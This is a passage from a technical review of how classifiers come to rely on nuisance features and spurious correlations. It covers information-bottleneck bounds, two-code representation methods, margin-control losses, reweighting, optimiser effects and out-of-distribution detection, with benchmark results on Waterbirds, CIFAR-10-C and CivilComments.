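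On two sets of film reviews labelled by sentiment, the method found no exploited features among the 13 it could test. Most of the 13 were words that express the sentiment itself, so an edit that preserves the sentiment should have little effect on the prediction. In a separate check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the features to define groups for the correction methods. On CivilComments, retraining BERT's last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to an earlier result of 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The features covered six of the dataset's eight demographic identities but missed "male" and "female". On HANS, a weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. The gain was this large partly because the starting point was weak, since Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had already reached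 66.3% with product of experts in 2019.

The edits can change more than the intended feature and often remove several at once, so the measured effect may overstate any one feature's influence. They also test whether a classifier uses a feature, not whether the feature's link with the label will change in other data.

*UNMASK* can't find a nuisance, such as writing style, that is hard to express as a simple test. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead look for concepts inside the classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. In a news-topic classifier, one feature responded to sports statistics. Their tool, SAEfarer, shows examples that activate a feature, the classifier's errors on them, and how its predictions vary with the feature's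 strength. These relationships are correlations, so an analyst who suspects a nuisance would need to change the feature to test whether the classifier relies on it.

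## Encoding the nuisance separately from the label information

Another group of methods splits each input into two codes, one for the information that predicts the label and one for everything else, which is meant to include the nuisance. The model predicts the label from the first code alone. These methods don't require anyone to record the nuisance or choose a biased model. But they treat information as a nuisance only if it is independent of the label, so they would miss the background in the animal collection, which is associated with the label.

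### The information bottleneck

Two-code methods build on the information bottleneck, a principle for deciding how much of the input a representation should keep. It looks for the representation r that maximises

I(r; y) − β · I(r; x).

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises information about the input, with β setting the penalty per bit. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the label information in the input, so that I(r; y) = I(x; y). A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation contains less information about the input. If every photograph clearly shows either a cow or a penguin, the minimal sufficient representation is a single bit that records which animal it is.

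In practice, researchers use a version called the variational information bottleneck. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code and then draws the number at random. This noise is necessary because a continuous code without noise could carry unlimited information. Training minimises the average of

−log q(y | r) + β · KL(p(r | x) ‖ N(0, I)),

where q is the classifier and N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution. The average of the KL term equals I(r; x) plus a mismatch that is never negative, so reducing it also limits I(r; x).

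### Why compression can remove a nuisance

The bottleneck never mentions a nuisance, but Achille and Soatto prove that it can remove one. If r is sufficient and z is a nuisance in their sense, independent of the label, then

I(r; z) ≤ I(r; x) − I(x; y).

The right-hand side is the information that r holds beyond what the label requires. The proof assumes that the nuisance and label affect r only through the input, and it has four steps:

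1. Processing the input can't add information, so I(r; y, z) ≤ I(r; x).
2. The chain rule splits the left-hand side into I(r; z) + I(r; y | z), which gives I(r; z) ≤ I(r; x) − I(r; y | z).
3. Because y and z are independent, knowing z leaves the uncertainty about y unchanged until r is also known, and then it can only reduce it. Therefore I(r; y | z) ≥ I(r; y).
4. Sufficiency means that I(r; y) = I(x; y), and substituting this gives the bound.

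For any sufficient representation, some nuisance also comes within H(y | x) of the bound, where H(y | x) is the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the input. If the input determines the label, H(y | x) is zero, so a sufficient representation carries no information about any nuisance if and only if it is minimal. This suggests that an analyst could remove all nuisances by compressing the representation, without listing them. Noise and pooling inside a network have a similar effect, as long as the last layer stays sufficient.

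Achille and Soatto illustrate this with a network trained to recognise 40 attributes of celebrity faces. They generated images from the network's representation. As they strengthened a related penalty on the information in the network's weights, the backgrounds and hairstyles became more random but the facial features stayed. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses the same bound to explain why label smoothing, which trains a model on softened labels, might remove nuisances.

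### What the bound assumes

The bound requires the representation to be sufficient. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, state it for any representation, but a constant representation is a counterexample. It contains no information about the input. If the input carries one bit of information about the label, the bound would then require I(r; z) to be at most −1, which is impossible because mutual information can't be negative.

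Independence matters more here, because step 3 fails without it. In the animal collection, the background carries 0.53 bits of information about the animal. If the representation r is the correct label, it contains 0.53 bits of information about the background, because knowing the animal helps to predict the background. But r is also sufficient and minimal, with I(r; x) = I(x; y) = 1, so the bound incorrectly gives zero for this information.

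Repeating the proof without independence gives a weaker bound:

I(r; z) ≤ I(r; x) − I(x; y) + I(y; z).

Compression can remove the first difference but not the last term. The remaining 0.53 bits are harmless if they come from recognising the animal, but the bound is the same if the model recognises the grass instead.

Achille and Soatto considered defining a nuisance as a variable that adds no information about the label once the input is known. This definition would have counted the background as a nuisance, but they rejected it as too weak. If the input determines the label, no variable adds information, so every variable would count as a nuisance, including the animal's shape.

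### One price for all information

A further difficulty is that the compression term charges the same for every bit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, split the information in a representation into a part that separates the labels and a part that varies within each label:

I(r; x) = I(r; y) + I(r; x | y).

Three one-bit codes for the animal photographs show the difference, if half the animals of each species face left:

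| What the code records | Information about the label | Information within each label |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 1 bit | 0 |
| Background | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Direction the animal faces | 0 | 1 bit |

The compression term penalises all three codes equally. The prediction term favours species, but a single β sets both the reward for the first column and the penalty on the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, on information within each label. This penalty compares each code with a typical distribution for its class instead of one distribution for all classes. Their gains were clearest in classification with little training data.

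The direction the animal faces adds a full bit to the second penalty, but the background adds only 0.47 bits. The more strongly the background correlates with the label, the less it adds, and a background that always matched the animal would add nothing. This penalty suits variation such as lighting or pose better than it suits a spurious correlation.

### Giving the nuisance its own code

A model can store the information it doesn't need for predicting the label in a second code instead of discarding it. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2018), the model predicts the label from the main code, and a decoder reconstructs the input from the second code and a noisy copy of the main one. The noise makes the main code unreliable for reconstruction, so the decoder's loss trains the encoder to put information in the second code, while the prediction loss trains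 it to put label information in the main one. Two more networks learn to predict each code from the other, and the encoder learns to make their predictions inaccurate.

Jaiswal and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 38 people under five kinds of lighting. A classifier using the main code identified the person with 95% accuracy. A classifier trained to recover the lighting from the same code was right 24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. From the second code, it was right 89% of the time. For two earlier methods that used lighting labels during training, a classifier could recover the lighting from the main code 57% of the time.

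The method can also help with a nuisance that nobody anticipated. After training it on rotated digits, the authors tested it on digits with thickened strokes. With the heaviest thickening, it was 60.6% accurate, compared with 53.4% for ordinary training. A method that had used the recorded rotation angles was 51.9% accurate, so removing rotation did not help with stroke thickness.

These successes depend on the nuisance being independent of the label. The training set had 190 photographs of faces, one for each combination of person and lighting, so the lighting carried no information about identity. Jaiswal and colleagues assume this independence and warn that the method may not work for fairness problems, where the data contain the unwanted association.

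### The nuisance-extended information bottleneck

Jeong and colleagues worry instead that a model may keep too little label information. Suppose that horns, body shape and grass each identify a cow well. A model can achieve a low training loss using only one of them, but it will fail if fog or blur later hides that one. They therefore consider corruptions that preserve the total label information in the input but remove whichever signals the model relies on. A model would have to use every signal that predicts the label to withstand every such corruption.

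Searching over all such corruptions is infeasible, so they use a nuisance code, u, alongside the main code, r. Their objective, the nuisance-extended information bottleneck, maximises

I(r; y) − β · I(r; x) − I(u; y) + α · I(x; r, u).

The first two terms are the ordinary bottleneck. The third penalises label information in the nuisance code, and the fourth rewards the two codes for jointly determining the input. If the two codes together must reproduce the horns, and the nuisance code cannot contain anything that predicts "cow", the main code has to encode the horns.

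The practical version trains an encoder, a classifier and a decoder on the sum of four losses:

- The variational bottleneck loss trains the main code to predict the label and limits its information about the input.
- The reconstruction loss is ‖x − g(r, u)‖² / ‖x‖², where g is the decoder, multiplied by α.
- For the nuisance loss, a separate classifier learns to predict the label from u, and the encoder learns to make that classifier give every label the same probability.
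- For the independence loss, another network learns to tell the pair (r, u) from draws of independent standard normal variables, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

The default settings were α = 10 and β = 0.0001. Equal probabilities are a suitable target when the labels are equally common, as in the main datasets that Jeong and colleagues used. If 90% of the examples had one label, the separate classifier would predict that label with probability 0.9 even from a nuisance code with no label information, and the loss would penalise the code.

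The nuisance code also needs information that classifiers tend to discard. A network's early layers contain fine details of an image that its later layers may lack, and Jeong and colleagues found that training became unstable when they computed u from the final layer. In convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, they instead record the average and variance of every filter's response at several layers, including early ones. Small networks then compute both codes from these statistics. For vision transformers, which represent an image as a grid of patches, they split each patch's final features in two. They average one half over the image to get r, and replace each patch's other half with the nearest entry in a learned list of 256 to get u.

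### A gap in the guarantee

Jeong and colleagues support this design with a lemma. Let x now be a corrupted input that has kept all of its label information. The lemma states that the main code also keeps all of it, I(r; y) = I(x; y), if three conditions hold:

1. The two codes together determine the input.
2. The nuisance code is independent of the label.
3. The two codes are independent of each other.

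The lemma is false as stated. Let r and u be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, let the input be the pair (r, u), and let the label be 1 when the flips differ:

| Main code r | Nuisance code u | Label y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The codes determine the input and are independent of each other. The nuisance code u is independent of the label, because the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either value of u. All three conditions therefore hold. But the main code r also contains no information about the label, for the same reason, even though the input determines the label completely.

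The error is in the last step of the proof. The first condition and the chain rule give

I(x; y) = I(r, u; y) = I(r; y) + I(u; y | r).

The proof reaches an equivalent expression and uses conditions 2 and 3 to cancel everything except I(r; y). Those conditions imply that u is independent of y and that u is independent of r. But cancelling the last term requires u to add no information about the label once r is known, and in the example u adds a full bit.

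A joint condition repairs the lemma. If u is independent of the pair (r, y), then

I(u; r, y) = I(u; r) + I(u; y | r) = 0,

so both terms are zero and the conclusion follows. This has the same form as the joint penalty in NuRD, with the nuisance code in place of a recorded nuisance, so a critic like NuRD's could enforce it.

The counterexample shows that the guarantee fails, but the method may still work, because training also rewards the main code for predicting the label and so would tend to move it away from the arrangement in the table. A more practical limitation is that the conditions must hold for the corrupted inputs, but training can enforce them only on the training images.

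### How well the method works

The largest gains came on small images. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of object, and CIFAR-10-C adds 15 corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. The second half of the table below covers ImageNet. ImageNet-C applies the same kinds of corruption, and its scores are error rates relative to those of an older network. The final row shows how much accuracy falls when an object's background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class.

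| Test (lower is better) | Ordinary training | Two codes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 error | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C error, highest severity | 26.5% | 19.5% |
| ImageNet error | 21.8% | 21.9% |
| ImageNet-C relative error | 58.6 | 57.5 |
| Error on sketches of ImageNet objects | 76.5% | 74.4% |
| Fall in accuracy with random backgrounds | 7.3 points | 7.1 points |

On CIFAR-10-C, the variational bottleneck without a nuisance code had an error of 24.9% at the highest severity, so compression alone accounts for little of the improvement. PixMix, which mixes training images with pictures of patterns, had a lower error than the two codes, at 14.9%, and combining PixMix with the two codes reduced the error to 11.4%.

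The improvement on ImageNet-C was only 1.1 points. The last row is the most relevant to spurious correlations, and it hardly changed. The two-code model was more accurate both on images with backgrounds from the same class (88.9% against 87.4%) and on images with random backgrounds (81.8% against 80.1%). But it depended on the background almost as much as before, since the gap between the two only fell from 7.3 to 7.1 points.

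Jeong and colleagues also removed one loss at a time from a convolutional version trained on CIFAR-10. With all the losses, the error on corrupted images was 23.3%. It rose to 29.2% without the reconstruction loss and to 24.1% without the nuisance loss, but fell to 22.4% without the independence loss. Learning to reconstruct images seems to matter more than separating the codes exactly. Jeong and colleagues suggest that forcing the codes to follow a normal distribution may be too restrictive.

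The closest earlier method is the disentangled information bottleneck, or DisenIB. It maximises

I(r; y) + I(x; u, y) − I(u; r),

so it reconstructs the input from the nuisance code and the true label, not from the nuisance code and the main code. The main code then has no role in reconstruction, and Jeong and colleagues point out that it could contain only a few shortcuts even when the objective is at its maximum. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all severities, DisenIB had an error of 15.2%, compared with 16.0% for ordinary training and 12.3% for their method. When they swapped the nuisance codes of two images, DisenIB's reconstructions often changed completely, so its nuisance code evidently still contained much of the object.

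### Does reconstruction preserve too much?

Reconstruction helped in those experiments, but others argue that it makes a model keep nuisances. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, considers models trained to reproduce or predict the raw input from a single code. With enough data, minimising their loss means maximising I(x; r). If the input consists of a signal S and independent noise N, then

I(x; r) = I(S; r) + I(N; r | S).

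A model that ignores the noise gives up the second term, so its loss is higher. Huang favours joint-embedding methods, which predict a learned representation of the missing or future part of the input. That representation can leave out the noise, in which case ignoring the noise doesn't raise the loss.

Huang tested this on simulated measurements that mixed a weak signal with a strong distractor, using codes of only four numbers. At the highest distractor strength, a simple linear model could recover 50% of the signal's variance and 62% of the distractor's from a reconstruction model's code, compared with 93% and 18% from the code of a basic joint-embedding model. The experiment doesn't closely match Huang's proof, which assumes that the nuisance can't help to predict the future. This distractor changed slowly and was easy to predict, so something other than unpredictability must explain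 why the joint-embedding model mostly ignored it.

Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solve linear versions of both approaches exactly and reach a more qualified conclusion. Reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant features are weak, and joint embedding when they are strong. Without labels, both approaches need the training data to be altered in ways that resemble the irrelevant variation, such as adding fog for foggy images, and more data can't make up for poorly matched alterations. In their analysis, supervised learning doesn't need matched alterations if it has enough labelled data, because it learns to ignore the irrelevant features anyway. But the analysis assumes that those features are random noise, independent of the useful ones. If the background were correlated with the label, as grass is with cows, more labelled data with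 the same correlation wouldn't teach the model to ignore it.

Huang's argument applies less directly when a model uses two codes. Together they must retain the nuisance to reconstruct the input, but the main code can drop whatever the nuisance code holds. The reconstruction loss still matters. When Jeong and colleagues replaced the pixel-by-pixel loss with one that compares brightness and structure, the average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 13.0% to 12.3%.

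### Why a correlated background goes into the main code

Training a two-code method tends to move the grass behind the cows into the main code, because the grass, like the horns, predicts "cow". Jeong and colleagues intend this. Balancing methods, such as that of Puli and colleagues, are instead meant to produce a representation without the background.

If the animal's shape determines the label, the main code can avoid the background by recording only the species, while the nuisance code records whether the background is the usual one for that species. The two codes together would determine the background. The nuisance code alone would carry no information about the species, because 90% of both cows and penguins appear on their usual background. The compression term favours this arrangement, since the main code then holds 1 bit instead of the 1.47 bits needed for species and background.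 But at β = 0.0001 the incentive is tiny, and the encoder would have to compare shape with background to compute the nuisance code.

If shape doesn't fully predict the label, the main code must also depend on the background. In the earlier example with two features that each match the label 90% of the time, one feature alone carries 0.53 bits about the label and both together carry 0.74. A sufficient main code must carry all 0.74 bits, so it has to depend on both features, even if one is a nuisance.

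The repaired lemma also would not protect the model when the correlation reverses. Grass is as informative about the animal after the reversal as before, so the main code could keep all the label information. But the trained classifier would still count grass towards predicting a cow.

Keeping every predictive signal helps when some signals disappear, as when fog hides a cow's horns, while balancing helps when a signal stays visible but its relationship with the label changes. An analyst could combine the two approaches by training both codes on balanced data, where the background no longer predicts the animal and can go into the nuisance code. That would require a recorded nuisance or a stand-in for it, which two-code methods were meant to do without.

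### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Nuisances also affect a model's ability to recognise when an input belongs to none of its classes. A detector gives each input a score, and its AUC measures how well that score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

A nuisance code can provide an extra score for detecting unfamiliar images. Jeong and colleagues train the nuisance code u to follow a standard normal distribution, so an image whose u is far from zero is unusual. They add −½‖u‖² to a score based on the predicted label probabilities. They tested this on OBJECTS, a benchmark that counts corrupted CIFAR-10 images as familiar, so a detector can't succeed by flagging every change in image quality. The average AUC rose from 78.4% for the best previous method to 87.2%. Without the nuisance score, their results average 82.4%, so the nuisance code accounts for more than half of the gain.

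The nuisance score helps most when unfamiliar images also differ in style. It didn't help separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with other classes, where the AUC was 0.86 with or without it. It would also be of little help with a boat photographed on the water when a model has learned to expect waterbirds there, because the water is familiar.

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) found that detection gets much worse as nuisance and label become more correlated in the training data. Inputs like the boat, which share a nuisance with the training data, remained especially hard to detect. Zhang and Ranganath explain the problem separately for two kinds of detector.

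Output-based detectors treat an input as unfamiliar when the classifier is unsure of its label. A classifier that relies on the background will confidently label the boat a waterbird, and a stronger correlation in training encourages this reliance. Feature-based detectors instead measure how far an input's representation lies from the nearest class. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

min over classes k of √[(r − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ_k)],

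where μ_k is the average representation of class k and Σ describes the spread within classes. If many of the features record the background, the boat resembles a waterbird on most of them. These detectors were less sensitive to the strength of the correlation, but often performed poorly at every strength.

For output-based detectors, Zhang and Ranganath train the classifier on data balanced by reweighting. For feature-based detectors, they add NuRD's joint independence penalty. The penalty covers the representation and the label jointly because the background can be independent of the representation overall and still be predicted from it once the label is known. On balanced data, for example, a feature that records whether bird and background match is independent of the background, but among waterbirds it determines the background exactly.

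They tested the approach on coloured digits, Waterbirds and celebrity faces. The unfamiliar inputs were new digits in familiar colours, land and water scenes without birds, and bald people for a hair-colour label. On Waterbirds with a 70% pairing, reweighting raised the AUC of an output-based detector from 82.1% to 86.9%. The difference is about two standard errors, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Ming and colleagues tried five methods designed for new environments and obtained AUCs between 81.1% and 82.9%, compared with 81.0% for their ordinary training. They used each background as an environment, which gives methods such as IRM little to compare.

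The independence penalty generally improved feature-based detection too, but not on the coloured digits, and the results on faces varied widely between runs when the correlation was strong. The representations still contained some information about the nuisance, so a stronger penalty might have helped. Using the image border instead of the recorded background gave similar results on Waterbirds. Training takes a lot of computation, because the critic has to update after every step of the classifier, but detection afterwards takes no more than with an ordinary classifier.

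The analyst still has to know the nuisance before training. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) surveys later alternatives, including training with examples of unfamiliar inputs and correcting the detector's scores after the classifier is trained.

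## Choosing a training loss that does not favour the nuisance

In Waterbirds, the bird in each photograph determines the label, so a model that recognised every bird would gain nothing from the background and would have the lowest possible loss on both the training and test data. Ordinary training searches for the lowest training loss, yet it produces models that use the background.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues attribute models' reliance on the nuisance to the loss function and the way gradient descent minimises it. Many models can fit the training data perfectly, and ordinary training tends to produce one that uses the nuisance.

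### Why the largest margin can favour the nuisance

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the sign of the model's output f(x) be its prediction. The margin on an example is y · f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

loss = log(1 + exp(−margin)).

This loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging a model's weights even after the model classifies every training example correctly. If a linear model can separate the two labels perfectly, the direction of its weights gradually approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

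Puli and colleagues show the consequence with inputs of 300 numbers. The first is the nuisance, which is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples. The second is the label itself, +1 or −1, and the other 298 are random noise. A model could always be right using the second number alone. After training on 1,000 examples, a linear model had 100% training accuracy and a loss of about one billionth. But even after 50,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy was below 40% when the nuisance had the same sign as the label in only 10% of examples.

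A simplified calculation shows how relying on the nuisance can give a smaller sum of squared weights than relying on the label feature. Suppose that the nuisance has the wrong sign in only 10 of the 1,000 examples, and that the noise in different examples doesn't overlap. A model that uses only the label feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so its sum of squares is 1. The nuisance is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 gives the other 990 examples a margin of 1 and contributes only 0.01 to the sum. The 10 exceptions then have a margin of −1. The model can raise each to 1 by memorising that example's noise, which adds about 4/298, or 0.013, per exception. The total is about 0.14, far less than 1. Memorised noise doesn't recur in new examples, so the model gets new exceptions wrong.

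The theorem by Puli and colleagues makes this precise. With high probability, the max-margin classifier depends more on the nuisance than on the label feature if:

- the training set is large enough, and fewer than a tenth of its examples are exceptions
- the number of input dimensions is at least a constant times the number of exceptions times log(3n), where n is the number of examples
- the scale of the nuisance exceeds a constant times the square root of the number of dimensions per exception.

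Accuracy on new exceptions is then no better than chance. The conditions can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, so the problem doesn't require an oversized model. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the 1,000-example experiment, the number of exceptions times log(3n) is about 800, well above the 300 dimensions, and the bounds in the proof need a constant much larger than 1. The proof therefore doesn't cover the experiment, although the model fails in the way the theorem describes.

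### Margin control

A model that used only the label feature would have the same margin on every example. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their setup, a model with equal margins must use only the label feature when there are more training examples than dimensions. Equal margins on 1,000 examples impose 1,000 equations on 300 weights, and the only solution puts all the weight on the label feature.

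They therefore propose losses that penalise margins beyond a threshold, which they call margin control. One of these losses follows cross-entropy up to a threshold u and then turns upwards. Writing m for the margin, it is

log(1 + exp(−m)) if m ≤ u,

log(1 + exp(m − 2u)) if m > u.

With u = 1, the loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1, and 1.31 at a margin of −1 or 3. A model that relies on the nuisance tends to have larger margins on the usual pairings than on the exceptions, so pushing all margins towards u discourages this reliance. Other versions keep cross-entropy and add a penalty, either λ · f(x)² or λ · log(1 + f(x)²). The squared penalty comes from earlier work and is called spectral decoupling.

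None of these losses requires the nuisance to be recorded in the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy when Puli and colleagues chose settings and stopping points using recorded groups in the validation data, and when they used only the average accuracy across labels. Just Train Twice is the two-stage method that trains a second model with extra copies of the examples the first model got wrong.

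| Method | Waterbirds, groups / no groups | Celebrity faces, groups / no groups | CivilComments, groups / no groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8% / 69.1% | 72.8% / 57.5% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% / 71.7% | 75.2% / 53.3% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Squared penalty | 80.5% / 78.7% | 81.4% / 70.3% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 78.2% / 77.9% | 82.8% / 74.2% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
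| Threshold loss | 75.9% / 74.5% | 81.1% / 76.7% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

The gains are clearest without recorded groups, where every margin-control loss beat both ordinary training and Just Train Twice on all three datasets. Each pass through the data took no longer than in ordinary training. But each figure averages only two runs, and the comparison on Waterbirds depends heavily on the set-up. Liu and colleagues originally reported 86.7% for Just Train Twice with recorded validation groups, well above every figure in the Waterbirds column.

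Ordinary training can sometimes have a similar effect. On the celebrity faces, changing the learning rate (the size of each update) and the weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights) raised worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both stop the margins from growing. In the best model, the loss was about the same on the usual pairings as on the exceptions.

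### When margin control is not enough

The argument requires a feature that fully determines the label. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, as in Coloured-MNIST, a model that uses only the digit can't have the same positive margin on every example. The most accurate predictor of the training labels also uses colour, so changing how training chooses among perfect models doesn't solve the problem. Some comments in CivilComments have ambiguous labels, and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* notes that even Waterbirds contains labelling errors. The training data must also include examples where the nuisance doesn't match the label. If every cow stood on grass and every penguin on snow, the background would determine the label too, and a model could achieve equal margins using either feature.

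Large networks can reach equal margins in many ways, including by memorising examples, so the proof that equal margins remove the nuisance doesn't apply to the networks in the table. The evidence that margin control helps these networks is experimental.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that a nuisance can dominate even when margins are controlled. They study linear networks on data that form clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on snow. Training minimises squared error, which also penalises outputs that overshoot their target. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the weight on a cluster's direction has size

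πμ / (σ² + πμ²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ is its centre's distance from zero and σ² is the average variance within clusters. With μ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82, while one with 5% gets 0.33. The weights become nearly equal only when the variance is close to zero. The label feature in the example by Puli and colleagues doesn't vary at all within a label, but a bird's appearance varies a great deal, so controlling margins may reduce reliance on the background without removing it.

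### Why reweighting can lose its effect

The max-margin explanation also shows why weighting the rare pairings can fail. At large margins, cross-entropy is close to exp(−margin). In the animal collection, a cow on snow has nine times the weight of a cow on grass, which has the same effect as subtracting log 9, or about 2.2, from its margin. If a model can fit every example, training keeps increasing the margins, so a fixed difference of 2.2 matters less and less. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* points out that weighted and ordinary training of a linear model then approach the same max-margin classifier.

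Subsampling can lead to a different classifier because it removes examples the model would otherwise have to fit. It also removes the main advantage of relying on the nuisance, which is that the model has only a few exceptions to memorise. In the same paper, a large network trained on celebrity faces with weighted examples had a worst-group accuracy below 40%. A large network trained on a balanced subset with 3.4% of the images reached 84.9%. A very small network, which couldn't fit every example, reached 74.4% with weighting.

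However, discarding data to balance only the labels can lower worst-group accuracy. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* reports this effect on Waterbirds, which has about 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird. Cutting the landbirds to match the number of waterbirds also discarded most of the rare landbirds on water.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to example weights that change during training, as in group DRO, if they settle at positive values. The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error, where every update adds a combination of the training inputs to the model's parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, so every weighting that reaches zero error ends at the same model. The paper confirms this with six images of digits,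 five zeros and a one, on which ordinary training, weighting and group DRO converged to the same parameters.

Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for extremely wide networks trained with squared error. A penalty on large weights changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to prevent a nearly perfect fit, which matches what Sagawa and colleagues found with group DRO.

These results describe the end of very long training, and weights can still help before then. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) finds that weights affect how quickly a model approaches its final margin, but not the margin itself. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which the effect of weights faded as training continued and regularisation partly restored it. This may explain why weighted sampling did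 well for Idrissi and colleagues, who used worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training. Weights can also have a lasting effect when a model has too few parameters to fit all the training examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies this case for last-layer retraining, where the numbers of parameters and examples are often similar.

Another solution is to use a loss that falls more slowly at large margins. If the loss is close to 1/margin², multiplying it by nine is the same as dividing the margin by three, and that factor of three still matters however large the margins become. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that, with losses of this kind, the final linear classifier depends on the weights. Puli and colleagues leave open whether such losses would still favour the nuisance when the examples are unweighted.

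### Which features a network learns first

The max-margin argument describes the solution that training converges to, and several papers from 2026 study how training reaches it. Lim and colleagues analyse wide networks through the neural tangent kernel, which treats a network as a linear model around its starting weights. The error along each feature shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ is larger for features shared by more of the data. The network therefore learns a background that appears in 95% of the pictures of a class sooner than it learns features that fewer pictures share. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a similar result for early training.

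The kernel approximation leaves out how a network's features change. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network without this approximation. The inputs are lists of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither is informative alone. The third value is the nuisance, which matches the label in all but a small share of examples. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a batch of examples.

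The network learns the nuisance first, and its reliance on the nuisance grows exponentially. The usual examples soon have large margins and contribute little to further updates, which slows the learning of the true rule. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the usual examples and 0% on the exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule if the nuisance were absent. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink faster than 1/log d.

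If the share stays constant, the network may recover. In simulations with enough exceptions, it eventually learned the true rule but kept the nuisance in a separate group of neurons. In a simplified model of one neuron, the true feature grows at a rate of

2p(1 − p) · log((1 − p)/p),

where p is the share of exceptions. This is 0.40 when p is 10% and 0.09 when it is 1%, so rarer exceptions make recovery much slower.

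### How the optimiser matters

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, predict that computing each update from the whole training set favours the nuisance, while small random batches favour the true feature. Smaller batches did reduce reliance on colour in their version of Coloured-MNIST. But the theory assumes the network already has separate parts for the two features. Their prediction doesn't directly conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, which requires very large batches.

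The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, can also affect whether a model learns the nuisance. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare SGD with Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the size of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. SGD tends to learn features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learns them together. In their test, each handwritten digit came with an added pixel whose position also revealed the label. When the pixel was dim, SGD learned the digit first and did better than Muon on images without the pixel, but when it was bright, SGD favoured the pixel and did worse.

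Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, also found that the best optimiser depends on the task. In one task, the label was the majority vote of 17 weak signals, and a stronger nuisance matched the label 90% of the time in training. When the nuisance contradicted the label, accuracy was 36% with SGD and 25% with Muon. In another task, where three rules applied to different examples, Muon reached 68% on the rarest rule and SGD reached 56%. When Zhang and Liu froze the weights attached to background noise at their starting values, both optimisers reached about 84%.

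Another task had 3,124 inputs, 3,044 of them irrelevant to the label. On the hardest half of the examples, all 20 optimiser settings scored about 50%, which is chance. Freezing the weights on the irrelevant inputs raised accuracy to 68–71% for the three optimisers tested. Blanking out those inputs after training didn't help, so the damage must have happened during training, as it would if the network had memorised noise. Freezing also cut the number of trainable weights from 800,514 to 21,250, which may account for some of the gain. The method also requires an analyst to know which inputs are irrelevant.

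## Testing whether a model still depends on the nuisance

Accuracy on data held out from the training set reveals almost nothing about reliance on a nuisance, because the held-out data contain the same correlation between the nuisance and the label. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, with each hospital supplying 98% of the images for one label. The classifier was 99.0% accurate on held-out images but only 55.3% accurate when both hospitals supplied equal numbers of healthy and cancerous images. An analyst can detect reliance on the nuisance only by changing its link with the label, editing the nuisance itself or examining the representation.

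### Changing the link between nuisance and label

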